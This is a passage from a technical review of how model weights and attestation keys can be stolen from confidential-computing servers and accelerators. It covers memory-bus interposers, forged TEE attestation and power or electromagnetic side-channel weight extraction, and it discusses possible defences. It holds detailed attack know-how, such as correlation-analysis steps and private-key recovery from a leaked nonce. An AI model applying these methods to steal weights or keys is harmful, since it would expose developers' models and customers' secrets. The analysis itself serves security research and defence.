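*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considered AI models sold inside devices, where the customer has the hardware. The researchers assumed that the CPU and GPU were secure and recorded only the PCIe traffic between them. The traffic was in plaintext, but NVIDIA had not documented its format. A single image produced millions of packets, many of them out of order, and only 1–2% were useful.

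The team first ran models they already knew. They noted which GPU program ran for each type of layer, and where in the commands to find the layer's settings and the location of its weights. They then recorded an unknown model processing one image, sorted the packets, and used their notes to rebuild the layers, settings and weights. This took 5–17 minutes for each of three image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs. In tests on 10,000 images, the copies matched the originals' accuracy of 98.25%, 93.59% and 91.45%.

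The recorder could store only 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and the traffic from a 500 MB model slightly exceeded that. Zhu and colleagues suggested using a larger recorder or capturing a model a few layers at a time. A model with 40 billion two-byte weights is 160 times as large as the 500 MB model, so copying it would take longer, but the principle would be the same.

Encrypting PCIe traffic was the most complete defence Zhu and colleagues considered. GPUs at the time could not do it, but the H100 can. The attack is still relevant to servers in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, where NVLink carries plaintext. NVLink's proprietary format offers limited protection, because Zhu and colleagues reverse-engineered enough of NVIDIA's closed command format for their attack. The greater obstacle is probably recording traffic on such a fast link without disturbing it.

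### Repeated values in encrypted memory

An attacker can put an interposer between a memory module and its motherboard slot. Memory encryption hides the data but not the addresses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) used the addresses alone to follow which parts of memory a protected program accessed. The newer attacks also exploit the ciphertext.

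Current server TEEs encrypt memory with AES-XTS or the closely related AES-XEX, according to Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. It calculates a mask T from the block's physical address and a secret key, then turns the plaintext P into the ciphertext

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption. The mask makes equal values look different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next, so the encryption is deterministic: the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The table shows this with invented ciphertexts, shortened to four digits. The last column shows what an observer would see if the processor also mixed in a counter that increased with every write.

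| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 9F3C | 51B8 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 27D1 | C40E |
| 3 | A | 0 | 9F3C | 7A62 |
| 4 | B | 0 | E855 | 0D97 |

With AES-XTS, the observer can tell that the first and third writes stored the same value. An observer who also knows that the first value was 0 can recognise every later 0 at address A. If only a few values are possible, the observer can compile a complete dictionary for that address.

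Repeated encrypted blocks should reveal little about a model's weights, because each block holds eight two-byte weights and the same combination of eight rarely recurs. Cryptographic keys are more vulnerable because programs often process them a few bits at a time.

### Counters, integrity trees and large memories

Intel's SGX processors for PCs did not have this weakness because their encryption changed with every write. They kept a counter for each block of memory and used it in both the encryption and the authentication tag. The counters were stored in main memory, where an attacker could restore an old block together with its old tag and counter. To detect this, the processor protected groups of counters with further counters, forming a tree whose top level stayed on the chip. A restored block would not match the tree, so the memory had freshness as well as confidentiality and integrity.

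Intel dropped this design for servers because the tree consumed too much memory and bandwidth, according to *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021). Each additional level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor may have to fetch a counter from every level before it can use a block. Storing more counters on the chip instead increases the protected memory only in proportion to the storage.

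*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel wanted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. This 2,048-fold increase would need four more levels in the tree of counters. If each block of counters covers eight blocks of the same size, the whole tree takes up 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/7 of the memory it protects, or about 146 GB for a terabyte. Caching some of the counters saves fetches, but Johnson and colleagues judged that it would not recover enough speed.

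According to their comparison of the two designs, the new one still stops software from reading, changing or replaying protected memory, but servers lost integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. Against those attacks, the new design provides confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, at a time when the system is not changing the data. An interposer left in a running server violates that condition.

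Intel kept the stronger protection on the link between two CPUs in the same server, where encryption with counters also detects altered and replayed messages. For this protection, each end of the link only has to keep a running count.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM uses a memory module that misreports its size. At start-up, the processor reads each module's size from a small SPD chip on the module. If the chip on a 32 GB module lists 64 GB, the processor assigns addresses to the extra 32 GB, but those addresses lead to the same storage cells as the first 32 GB. An attacker can then reach a protected cell through its second address, or alias, which the processor does not guard.

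SecurityWeek reported that researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham used this method to defeat the memory protection of AMD SEV-SNP with about $10 of equipment. An attacker normally needs brief access to the module, but some manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an administrator could then carry out the attack using only software.

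The remedy is to test for aliases at start-up. *Rogue Memory*, a Q&A from the BadRAM team, says Intel's server processors already did this and AMD added checks to its firmware. It also says the counters and integrity tree in the older SGX design "almost entirely" remove the danger.

Battering RAM gets past the start-up test with an interposer that passes signals through normally while the server starts, then redirects some addresses after the test. KU Leuven says the device costs less than €50. Johnson and colleagues had written that no additional hardware could detect two protected addresses sharing one location while the machine was running, so Intel relied on the start-up test for that case.

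The attack gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. Because server SGX encrypts all its TEEs with the same key, an attacker could record another program's ciphertext, assign the same address to a TEE of their own, and replay the recording there for the processor to decrypt. Intel TDX gives each confidential virtual machine its own key, so the replayed data would decrypt to nonsense.

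TDX can also store a 28-bit authentication tag in the memory's error-correction bits. A simple aliasing interposer replays the data without the matching tag, so the tag would match only by chance, about once in 268 million attempts. An interposer that could record and replay both the data and the tag would defeat this check, but it would be much harder to build.

| Attack | Access and cost | Memory | Type | Processors affected | What the researchers obtained |
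|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SPD chip on a memory module; about $10 | Modules with a rewritable SPD chip | Active | AMD with SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | Interposer; under €50 | DDR4 | Active | Third-generation Xeon with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP | Read and write access to SGX memory; a way past SEV-SNP's protections |
| WireTap | Interposer; cost not stated | DDR4 | Passive | Third-generation Xeon with SGX | SGX attestation key |
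| TEE.fail | Interposer and control of the host's operating system; under $1,000 | DDR5 | Passive | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP | Intel certification key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail only record traffic on the memory bus. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap for DDR4, the older of the two current generations of server memory, then extended it to DDR5 as TEE.fail. According to Intel, WireTap attacked SGX by building a dictionary that linked ciphertexts to values.

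DDR5 is faster and was expected to be much more expensive to record. Chuang and colleagues cite Lee, Jung and colleagues as putting the cost of recording a memory bus at around $170,000. They built their own set-up for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts and outdated measuring equipment. That price excludes the team's expertise and time, but other attackers can now reuse much of the method.

The set-up records only one of a server's sixteen memory channels, so the team changed the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel and to run the protected program in small, predictable steps. A thief would have to break into the operating system first, but a cluster's operator already controls it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) cites a press estimate that the attack takes three minutes, presumably excluding preparation.

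The main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which each server uses to certify the attestation keys that sign its SGX and TDX reports. A small Intel program holds the certification key and runs in its own TEE, whose contents pass through main memory. When this program signs, it multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret random number k. To save time, it prepares a table of multiples of the point, then processes k a few bits at a time, looking up one entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, for example, a table of 16 entries and 64 lookups would cover a 256-bit k.

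Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries and matched them with the entry the program used at each step, which gave them k. The standard signature equation then gives the private key d:

d = (s·k − z)/r mod n

Here r and s make up the signature, z comes from the signed message, and n is a public constant of the curve. The attacker can obtain all four, so learning k from one signing operation is enough to recover the private key.

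On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an ordinary cryptographic program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program was written to take the same time whatever the key, which defeats timing attacks but does not stop ciphertexts from repeating. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer bypasses it by reading the bus directly. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, so the attack on AMD exposes a program's secrets but does not let the attacker forge attestation reports.

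Attackers can sometimes steal attestation secrets without opening a server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that recovers the seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The attack exploits flaws in the security processor and the chip's fuse controller.

### How a stolen CPU key defeats GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues also tested dstack, which Phala Network developed for running software in TDX. They forged the CPU's attestation and presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. This let two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, pass NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

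The certificates normally form the following chain:

1. Intel certifies the server's Provisioning Certification Key.
2. That key certifies an attestation key.
3. The attestation key signs a report identifying the software in the confidential virtual machine.
4. That software checks the GPU's report and asks for the customer's secrets.

The attacker breaks the second link in the chain by using the stolen key to certify an attestation key of their own. They then sign a report claiming that an unprotected machine is a confidential virtual machine running the approved software. The GPU's report is still genuine, but it proves only that some NVIDIA GPU is in protected mode. The customer relies on the software in the virtual machine to check that this GPU is the one doing the work. A fresh challenge does not help, because the attacker can forward it to the real GPU elsewhere and return the answer.

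In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues recorded the CPU's DDR5 memory traffic but not the GPU's. They did not break NVIDIA's certificates or extract a key from a GPU. The forgery would therefore not expose the weights in HBM of a model already running inside a genuine confidential virtual machine on a genuine protected GPU. However, it could lead the customer to send the next copy of the model to a machine without that protection.

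### What one forged node could obtain

In a cluster of 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, a single forged server could obtain far more than its share of the model. The risk is greatest when servers are admitted to the cluster. If the developer's key server gives each one the key to the whole checkpoint, the forged server can decrypt the entire model before training begins. Encrypting each part of the checkpoint with a separate key would avoid this.

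How much of the model a forged node can copy during training depends on how the developer has divided the model. Even with fully sharded data parallelism, every accelerator collects all the weights layer by layer, so a forged node can copy the whole model in a single training step. If the layers are spread across 16 servers and stay there, the node gets about a sixteenth of the weights. An operator could try to collect the rest by simulating failures so that the forged node takes over other servers' layers.

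The node also receives training examples. If each server processes an equal random share, one forged server receives 0.08% of the data in each pass, unless the developer has given every node the key to the full data set. It can also send false gradients, as any compromised member can.

When nodes share a key, compromising one node also compromises the others. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a blockchain whose validators all hold the same master key inside SGX. They extracted one node's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A training cluster that protected its traffic with one group key would have the same weakness.

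As Sakurai points out, Intel's certificate links an attestation key to the identity of the chip it came from. A key server could therefore limit an attacker to one forged node per stolen key, rather than an unlimited number, by refusing to admit the same chip twice. However, one forged node may be enough to take the weights.

### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but do not regard them as failures of their products. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing the limits it had published in 2021, and said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names the newer Xeon processors that the extended attack affects and repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel advises customers to find out how a machine is physically protected before trusting it.

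AMD likewise plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a bulletin that credits the researchers behind Battering RAM. AMD did act on BadRAM, probably because that attack sometimes needs no physical access.

NVIDIA's position is harder to defend because its August 2025 white paper promised protection from interposers on the CPU's memory bus, a protection that only Intel's and AMD's processors could provide. Two months later, TEE.fail showed that customers would have been wrong to rely on that promise.

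Chuang and colleagues respond to the vendors by pointing to how people use TEEs. Many blockchain services admit any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of its location or owner, so that users do not have to trust operators. Some of these services dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work. Equipment costing under $1,000 makes that argument much weaker. The press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) likewise attributes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" to companies, large and small, that use TEEs.

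Intel is right that it disclosed the limitation, but a customer's verifier checks the attestation result, not footnotes in technical papers. The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the fully trusted attestation status "UpToDate". Equipment this cheap is also hard to reconcile with the Confidential Computing Consortium's aim of making attacks by the operator uneconomical, particularly when the target is a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

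Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider's guards and mainly fears other tenants or a hacked hypervisor, but it leaves out one of the main threats for a developer who suspects the cluster's owner. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check where a machine is or accept only particular CPUs, but this does little to restrain the owner of an approved machine.

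### Possible repairs and their costs

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so a full fix requires new chips. Intel recommends the authentication tags against Battering RAM, and they are available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The tags detect altered memory but do not stop ciphertexts from repeating, so they do not protect against an attacker who only records traffic on the memory bus.

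Randomised encryption would stop an observer from recognising repeated values, and so would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail as the researchers carried them out. If the processor kept an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block, the counters would take up 12.5% of the protected memory and require extra fetches. An active attacker could still restore an old counter along with the old data, unless the processor also had a freshness tree.

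Protecting a full terabyte with an integrity tree would bring back the overhead that led Intel to abandon it. A processor could instead use a tree to protect a small region reserved for keys, and ordinary encryption for everything else. Johnson and colleagues note that SGX was designed to allow more than one form of memory protection. The 512 MB the old design could cover would be ample for keys, but programmers would have to always keep secrets inside the region.

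*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to detect replay on the memory bus without an integrity tree. The processor and the memory module share a secret key and a counter, which they use to encrypt the authentication tags passing between them. This requires additional logic in each module and a larger trusted computing base. The module's maker would have to install and certify an identity key, and the processor would have to attest the module at start-up. Because the scheme protects only the tags, a developer worried about passive recording would still need randomised encryption for the data.

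Putting the CPU's memory inside its package would remove the exposed bus, so an attacker would have to open the package, as with the accelerator's HBM. The main drawback is limited capacity. An H100 has 80 GB of memory in its package, while Intel wanted to protect a terabyte on a server. Keeping only the attestation keys on the chip would be much cheaper. However, the attack on EPYC Milan shows that software flaws can expose secrets on the chip too, and the attack on Secret Network shows that an attacker can target an application's keys instead.

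Tying the CPU's and GPU's attestations together would require little extra hardware but would give only partial protection. If both reports had to name the same encrypted session, an attacker could no longer use a report from a GPU in another computer. But they could connect a real GPU to a fake virtual machine, which would act as the driver in the key exchange and receive all the session keys. Both reports would then match, and the attacker could still read everything the machine sent to the GPU.

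A stronger solution is for customers to encrypt their secrets to a key that never leaves the accelerator, as in Graphcore's design, which does not rely on the CPU for security. An attacker could not then use a stolen CPU key to obtain the weights. NVIDIA's GPUs would need substantial changes to work this way, because software on the CPU controls what they compute and can make them copy their memory out.

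None of these changes to memory encryption has reached customers' servers, and Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Intel's next server processor, whose encryption engine covers both DDR memory and memory attached through CXL, a newer expansion link. Wider coverage does not by itself mean that the encryption is randomised or protects freshness. The memory system is designed for up to 1.6 TB/s, and any counters the processor had to fetch would use some of that bandwidth.

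*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), also from Intel, proposes a format for signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier could use these statements to reject a key stolen from an unknown machine, but not a key that a named owner had extracted from its own servers.

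## Reading models from power use and electromagnetic emissions

Someone who taps an encrypted memory bus sees only ciphertext, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. The computation affects how much current the chip draws and what electromagnetic field it emits, and an attacker can measure both without opening the chip's package. Researchers have used such measurements to work out the structure of neural networks and recover some of their weights. They mostly tested small devices running trained models, and a large accelerator is a much harder target during training.

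### Why switching circuits leak

A chip represents each bit as a voltage. Changing a bit moves electric charge, so the chip draws slightly more current when more bits change at once. The current creates a magnetic field, which a small probe near the chip or its power supply can detect. A trace is a recording of the power or field strength during a computation.

To connect a trace with data, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts how strong the signal will be. One common model counts the 1s in a value (its Hamming weight). Another counts the bits that change when one value replaces another (the Hamming distance). For example, replacing 1100 with 1111 changes two bits. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Hamming weight usually fits values travelling over a bus, and the Hamming distance fits a register (a small store inside the processor)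 when a new value overwrites the old one.

A single register contributes little to the total signal, because thousands of other circuits switch at the same time. An attacker therefore has to record the same computation many times with different inputs and look for a statistical pattern.

### Correlation analysis with an 8-bit weight

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Suppose a register holds a running sum y, and the processor adds the product of an input x and a secret weight w. The register changes from y to y + wx, so the number of bits that flip is

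h = HD(y, y + wx)

where HD is the Hamming distance. The attacker knows y and x but not w. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try all of them:

1. Run the network on many known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. Guess a value for w and calculate how many bits would flip for each input.
3. Calculate the correlation between these predictions and the measured power.
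4. Repeat this for the other 255 values and keep the guess with the highest correlation.

The table shows an invented example with four traces and four of the guesses. The true weight is 3.

| Trace | Sum y | Input x | Flips if w = 2 | Flips if w = 3 | Flips if w = 5 | Flips if w = 7 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| 2 | 21 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 57 |
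| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 29 |
| Correlation with power | | | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.47 | −0.12 | |

The correct guess has the highest correlation with the measurements, but only by a small margin. With so few traces, a wrong guess can easily match by chance, and real measurements are far noisier than these. The number of traces needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation for the correct guess. If noise reduces ρ from 0.1 to 0.01, the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces.

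Once the attacker knows one weight, they can calculate the next running sum and attack the next weight. A layer with a million weights therefore takes 256 million guesses, which is feasible, whereas guessing all the weights at once would not be.

The first weight is harder to recover than later ones. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) could not identify it directly even with 100,000 traces, although they found the next two weights by assuming they knew the first. There is no earlier sum to add to the first product, so doubling the weight only shifts the product's bits by one place, and guesses of w and 2w predict almost the same number of bit flips. One solution is to guess the first two weights together, which takes 65,536 guesses.

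### What an attacker could recover

A model's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers) is the easiest target because each layer produces a long and distinctive pattern. It is probably also the least valuable target, and the encrypted traffic between accelerators already reveals part of it.

The weights are much more valuable, but an attacker has to recover far more of them. A model with 40 billion two-byte weights contains 640 billion secret bits, and the attacker has to repeat the correlation analysis for each weight.

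An attacker would gain the most from the least data by extracting the keys in an accelerator's root of trust. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes. As Li and colleagues explain, the usual attack on AES guesses one byte at a time, so it needs only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. An attestation key is only a few hundred bits long, but a forged report signed with it could be enough to obtain the whole model.

Signing gives the attacker a suitable calculation to measure. In the signature scheme that TEE.fail attacked, the signer multiplies the private key by a number r, which is public and different in every signature. This resembles multiplying a fixed model weight by a known, changing input. An operator can start its own virtual machine on the accelerator and should be able to request as many signed reports as it wants.

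The experiments described below all targeted models, so they don't show how well an accelerator's security processor would resist such an attack.

### Architectures from a power cable and an Edge TPU

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a desktop GPU's power cable. The GPU paused briefly between operations, which split the sensor's trace into recognisable steps. The team trained a neural network to identify each step, then estimated each layer's settings and adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

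The method used by Maia and colleagues needed only a single trace. On an NVIDIA Titan V, it identified steps with 96.8% accuracy and reconstructed the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. It also worked when trained on one GPU and tested on another of the same model. But the signal depended on the type of operation and not on the numbers involved, so the team could not recover any weights and had to train their copies from scratch.

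Later studies used probes close to the chip. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined electromagnetic and timing measurements to distinguish architectures on a small NVIDIA board, but the attacker needs a list of candidate models. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) described an attack that works without such a list on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras. The researchers ran possible layers on the same device and compared the traces with the target's, one layer at a time. This recovered the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy, including for deep image-recognition models such as ResNet-50. It did not recover the weights.

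TPUXtract requires the attacker to run their own models on the target device. A thief is unlikely to have that access, but the owner of a cluster can run its own jobs on the same accelerator before or after a customer uses it. NC State says its researchers disclosed the vulnerability to Google.

Electromagnetic emissions can also reveal inputs. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues use them to recover data processed by the Edge TPU. They point out that attackers can get to edge devices more easily than to machines in a data centre. The data centre's operator, however, already has physical access to those machines.

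### Weights from small GPUs

Horvath and colleagues describe BarraCUDA as the first published attack to recover weights from a GPU through physical emissions. They attacked two NVIDIA boards for embedded devices, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe among the capacitors near the chip. They first studied an identical board whose weights they could set, to learn when each running sum appeared in the trace. They then used correlation analysis on the target.

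On the Orin Nano, recovering a one-byte weight took 300,000 traces on average, which the team recorded in a day. Two-byte weights on the older Jetson Nano needed up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. The same traces can be used for every weight, so attacking more layers should not require more recordings, but it does require more computation, which took the team five to six minutes per weight. At five minutes each, 40 billion weights would take one machine about 380,000 years, or 10,000 machines 38 years. Better software could reduce this time considerably, but not enough to make the theft quick.

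Newer GPUs do most of their matrix arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which perform many multiplications in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) exploits this parallelism. In its test, one instruction multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs and overwrote 16 registers at once. If an attacker predicts the bit flips in only one register, the flips in the other 15 act as noise. *Kraken* instead predicts the total for all 16. If the registers leak equally and independently, this raises the correlation by a factor of √16 = 4 and cuts the number of traces needed to a sixteenth.

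Kraken recovered all 288 one-byte weights in the first layer of a small network on an Orin Nano. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. It contrasts this with "millions" for BarraCUDA, but that figure describes BarraCUDA's harder cases, and BarraCUDA's average for one-byte weights on the same type of board was also 300,000. Combining several moments when the chip used the same weight helped further. In one example, the correct value ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

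Both attacks on one-byte weights used chosen inputs. Several weights contributed to each sum, so the researchers isolated one by setting the inputs for the other weights to zero. Without choosing the inputs, an attacker would have to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256.

### A language model from one metre away

Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna up to a metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They could see how many tokens (pieces of text) the model generated and how processing time changed with the number of inputs in a batch.

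They then tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer. They used 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 recordings of each, for two million recordings in total. The antenna was a metre away, with the computer's glass panel in between. The correct value ranked first of 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Moving the antenna to 25 cm and removing the glass gave better results with half as many recordings.

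This is good evidence that weights affect the signal at a distance, but it is far from a practical way to steal them, and the researchers themselves call the attack a proof of concept. Each calculation combined eight weights, and the team assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them. If the attacker knew none, finding one weight could mean testing 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion. That search would also require keeping the other inputs constant, which is difficult because a language model turns each token into a fixed set of numbers.

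| Attack | Device | Position of sensor | Traces | Weights recovered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Beside the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Known inputs |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip | 300,000 on average | 316 in one layer | Chosen inputs |
| Kraken, near field | Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | 288 in one layer | Chosen inputs |
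| Kraken, far field | RTX 4090 | 1 m away, behind glass | 2 million | One of three ranked first | Seven of eight weights known |

### From small devices to a training cluster

None of these experiments used an H100 or a comparable accelerator, and none recorded a training run. Researchers have measured how parallel circuits and larger batches affect the attack, but only on small chips. Conclusions about training clusters are therefore mostly extrapolations.

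Parallel circuits make the attack harder, but attackers can sometimes overcome this. Li and colleagues built small grids of multipliers similar to those in Google's TPUs. They recovered all the weights from a column of three multipliers using 20,000 traces. From a three-by-three grid, they recovered only 30% of the weights using 460,000 traces, because several multipliers used the same input at once and their signals overlapped. After studying an identical device whose weights they could change, they recovered all the grid's weights using 40,000 traces. Their test circuit ran hundreds of times more slowly than a GPU, which made its signals easier to separate.

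A rough calculation shows how the difficulty might grow with the size of the chip. The Orin Nano has eight multiprocessors, the blocks that contain a GPU's arithmetic circuits. Suppose a larger chip has 128, all working on unrelated data, and their signals reach the sensor at equal strength. If most of the noise comes from the other multiprocessors, the attacker needs about 16 times as many traces, or 4.8 million instead of 300,000. A probe close to the chip would need fewer because it picks up the nearest circuits most strongly. BarraCUDA suggests using several probes on a data-centre GPU, at a higher cost, but does not test this. Removing the cooler from a powerful accelerator to place a probe could also make it overheat.

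Increasing the batch from one input to 16 raised the number of traces BarraCUDA needed from 300,000 to 500,000. The GPU used 14 times as many threads but was too small to run them all at once, so the larger batch mainly took longer. A data-centre accelerator can run many more threads at once, so it may hide the signal better. But a larger batch also uses each weight more often, which gives an attacker who knows the inputs more data about that weight. When recovering model architectures, Maia and colleagues found that larger batches made the signal clearer.

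Neighbouring chips interfere less with a probe placed beside one chip than with a distant antenna. In a workstation with several GPUs, Maia and colleagues had no trouble isolating one GPU's signal when the power cables were more than 7 mm apart. An antenna a metre from a server would receive signals from all eight accelerators, which would probably be running similar calculations at similar speeds. The Kraken experiment used only one GPU, so it is unknown whether an attacker could separate eight signals.

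Training also changes the weights at every step, but correlation analysis requires a weight to stay the same across measurements. If an attacker collected one useful measurement per step, and each step lasted 14 seconds, 300,000 measurements would take 49 days, and by then the weights would be very different. The attacker would instead have to combine many uses of a weight within a single step, whereas Kraken combined only two or three. A batch of a million tokens can involve each weight in a million multiplications, but training may spread these over thousands of accelerators.

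An operator might get around this obstacle by repeatedly restarting the job from the same checkpoint. If the program processes the same data in the same order, the accelerators repeat nearly the same calculations, and the operator can average the recordings to reduce noise. A key server that limits restarts would therefore help against power analysis as well as replay. No published experiment in this group tested the obstacle or this way around it.

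The attacker's biggest difficulty is probably not knowing the inputs. Correlation analysis needs the input x to predict how many bits flip, and in confidential training the examples reach the accelerator encrypted. Some of the training text may be public, but the attacker would still need to know which examples the accelerator was processing at each moment. Even knowing this would not be enough for a language model trained from scratch, because its first layer turns tokens into secret numbers. Kraken could calculate those numbers because Llama's weights are public.

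A finished model is easier to attack because its weights no longer change. If the cluster's operator also runs the model for users, the operator can submit its own queries too. Horvath and colleagues describe another case that favours the attacker, in which a company adapts a public model by training a small set of additional weights. The attacker then already knows most of the model and only has to recover the additional weights.

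### Masking keys and matrix arithmetic

Masking breaks the link between a secret and the signal by splitting the secret into random parts. To mask an 8-bit weight w, the chip picks a new random number r each time and stores w − r and r separately, with both numbers wrapping around at 256. If w is 73 and r is 200, the parts are 129 and 200. Either part alone is random, so its power use reveals nothing about w. The chip can still multiply by an input x, because

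wx = (w − r)x + rx

Splitting a weight into two parts takes two multiplications instead of one. If the chip also splits the input into two parts, it needs four. An attacker can still try to combine measurements of both parts. Splitting each number into three parts makes that harder but requires nine multiplications.

Even the simplest version could require almost twice as many accelerators for the same training run, because it doubles the work of multiplying matrices, which is most of what an accelerator does. The method also relies on whole numbers that wrap around exactly. Training normally uses floating-point numbers, and their rounding would leave errors. Functions between the matrix multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need special circuits because the chip cannot apply them to each part separately.

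A block that handles keys is much better suited to masking. Cryptography already uses whole numbers that wrap around, so the random parts cancel out exactly. The block is also small and rarely busy. If it took up 0.1% of the chip, making it nine times larger would add only 0.8% to the chip's area, and it would hardly matter if signing an attestation report took nine times as long. The engines that encrypt NVLink traffic are an intermediate case. They use their keys constantly and have to keep up with the link, so masking them would add more overhead, but stealing one of those keys exposes only the traffic encrypted with it.

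Designers can also limit how often the chip uses a key. Attackers need many measurements, so a delay between signatures would slow them down. The H100's permanent identity key certifies the attestation key when the chip starts. If an operator had to restart the chip for each measurement and a restart took one minute, 100,000 measurements would take 69 days. That delay would not stop an operator with years of access, and a better attack might need fewer measurements.

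### Shuffling and random weights

Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which part of the trace belongs to which weight. If a calculation can happen at any of n moments, a fixed point in the trace contains it only one time in n. The correlation falls to 1/n of its original value, and the attacker needs about n² times as many traces, although adding up the signal from all n moments can reduce this to about n times as many. But an accelerator performs thousands of multiplications at once, so it has much less of a sequence to shuffle. For this reason, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, consider shuffling incompatible with the parallel design of GPUs and TPUs.

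One proposed defense is to train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and have the accelerator pick a version at random each time it runs the model. Kurian and colleagues tested this on an Edge TPU without changing its hardware or firmware. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the protected models took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run, partly because the Edge TPU cannot skip the unused versions of some layers and has to calculate them all. Training took 1.9 to 30 times as long, depending on the model and the number of versions.

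The protection varied by layer. The team measured leakage with a standard statistical test that compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. A score above 4.5 indicates a detectable leak, though not necessarily an exploitable one. In a small two-layer network with two versions of each layer, the score for the second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the score for the first layer fell only from 155 to 152. Randomising the weights does not hide the inputs, which dominate the signal in the first layer.

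With eight very different versions, the score for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, and the first layer's score fell to 42. However, this test used only 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 for the earlier one. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so this difference alone would reduce it by more than half. The real improvement is therefore smaller than the drop in raw scores. The overhead might be acceptable for a camera, but a developer training a large model could hardly accept it.

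### Noise, shielding and sensors

Random activity on the chip can hide the signal, but an attacker can compensate by collecting more traces. Maia and colleagues ran other programs on the GPU while their sensor recorded. The attack's accuracy fell below 50% when those programs used around 45–50% of the GPU. An accelerator in a training run has little spare capacity for extra programs, which also consume power. Maia and colleagues also added useless layers to the model to disrupt the reconstruction, which slowed the model in proportion to the number and size of those layers.

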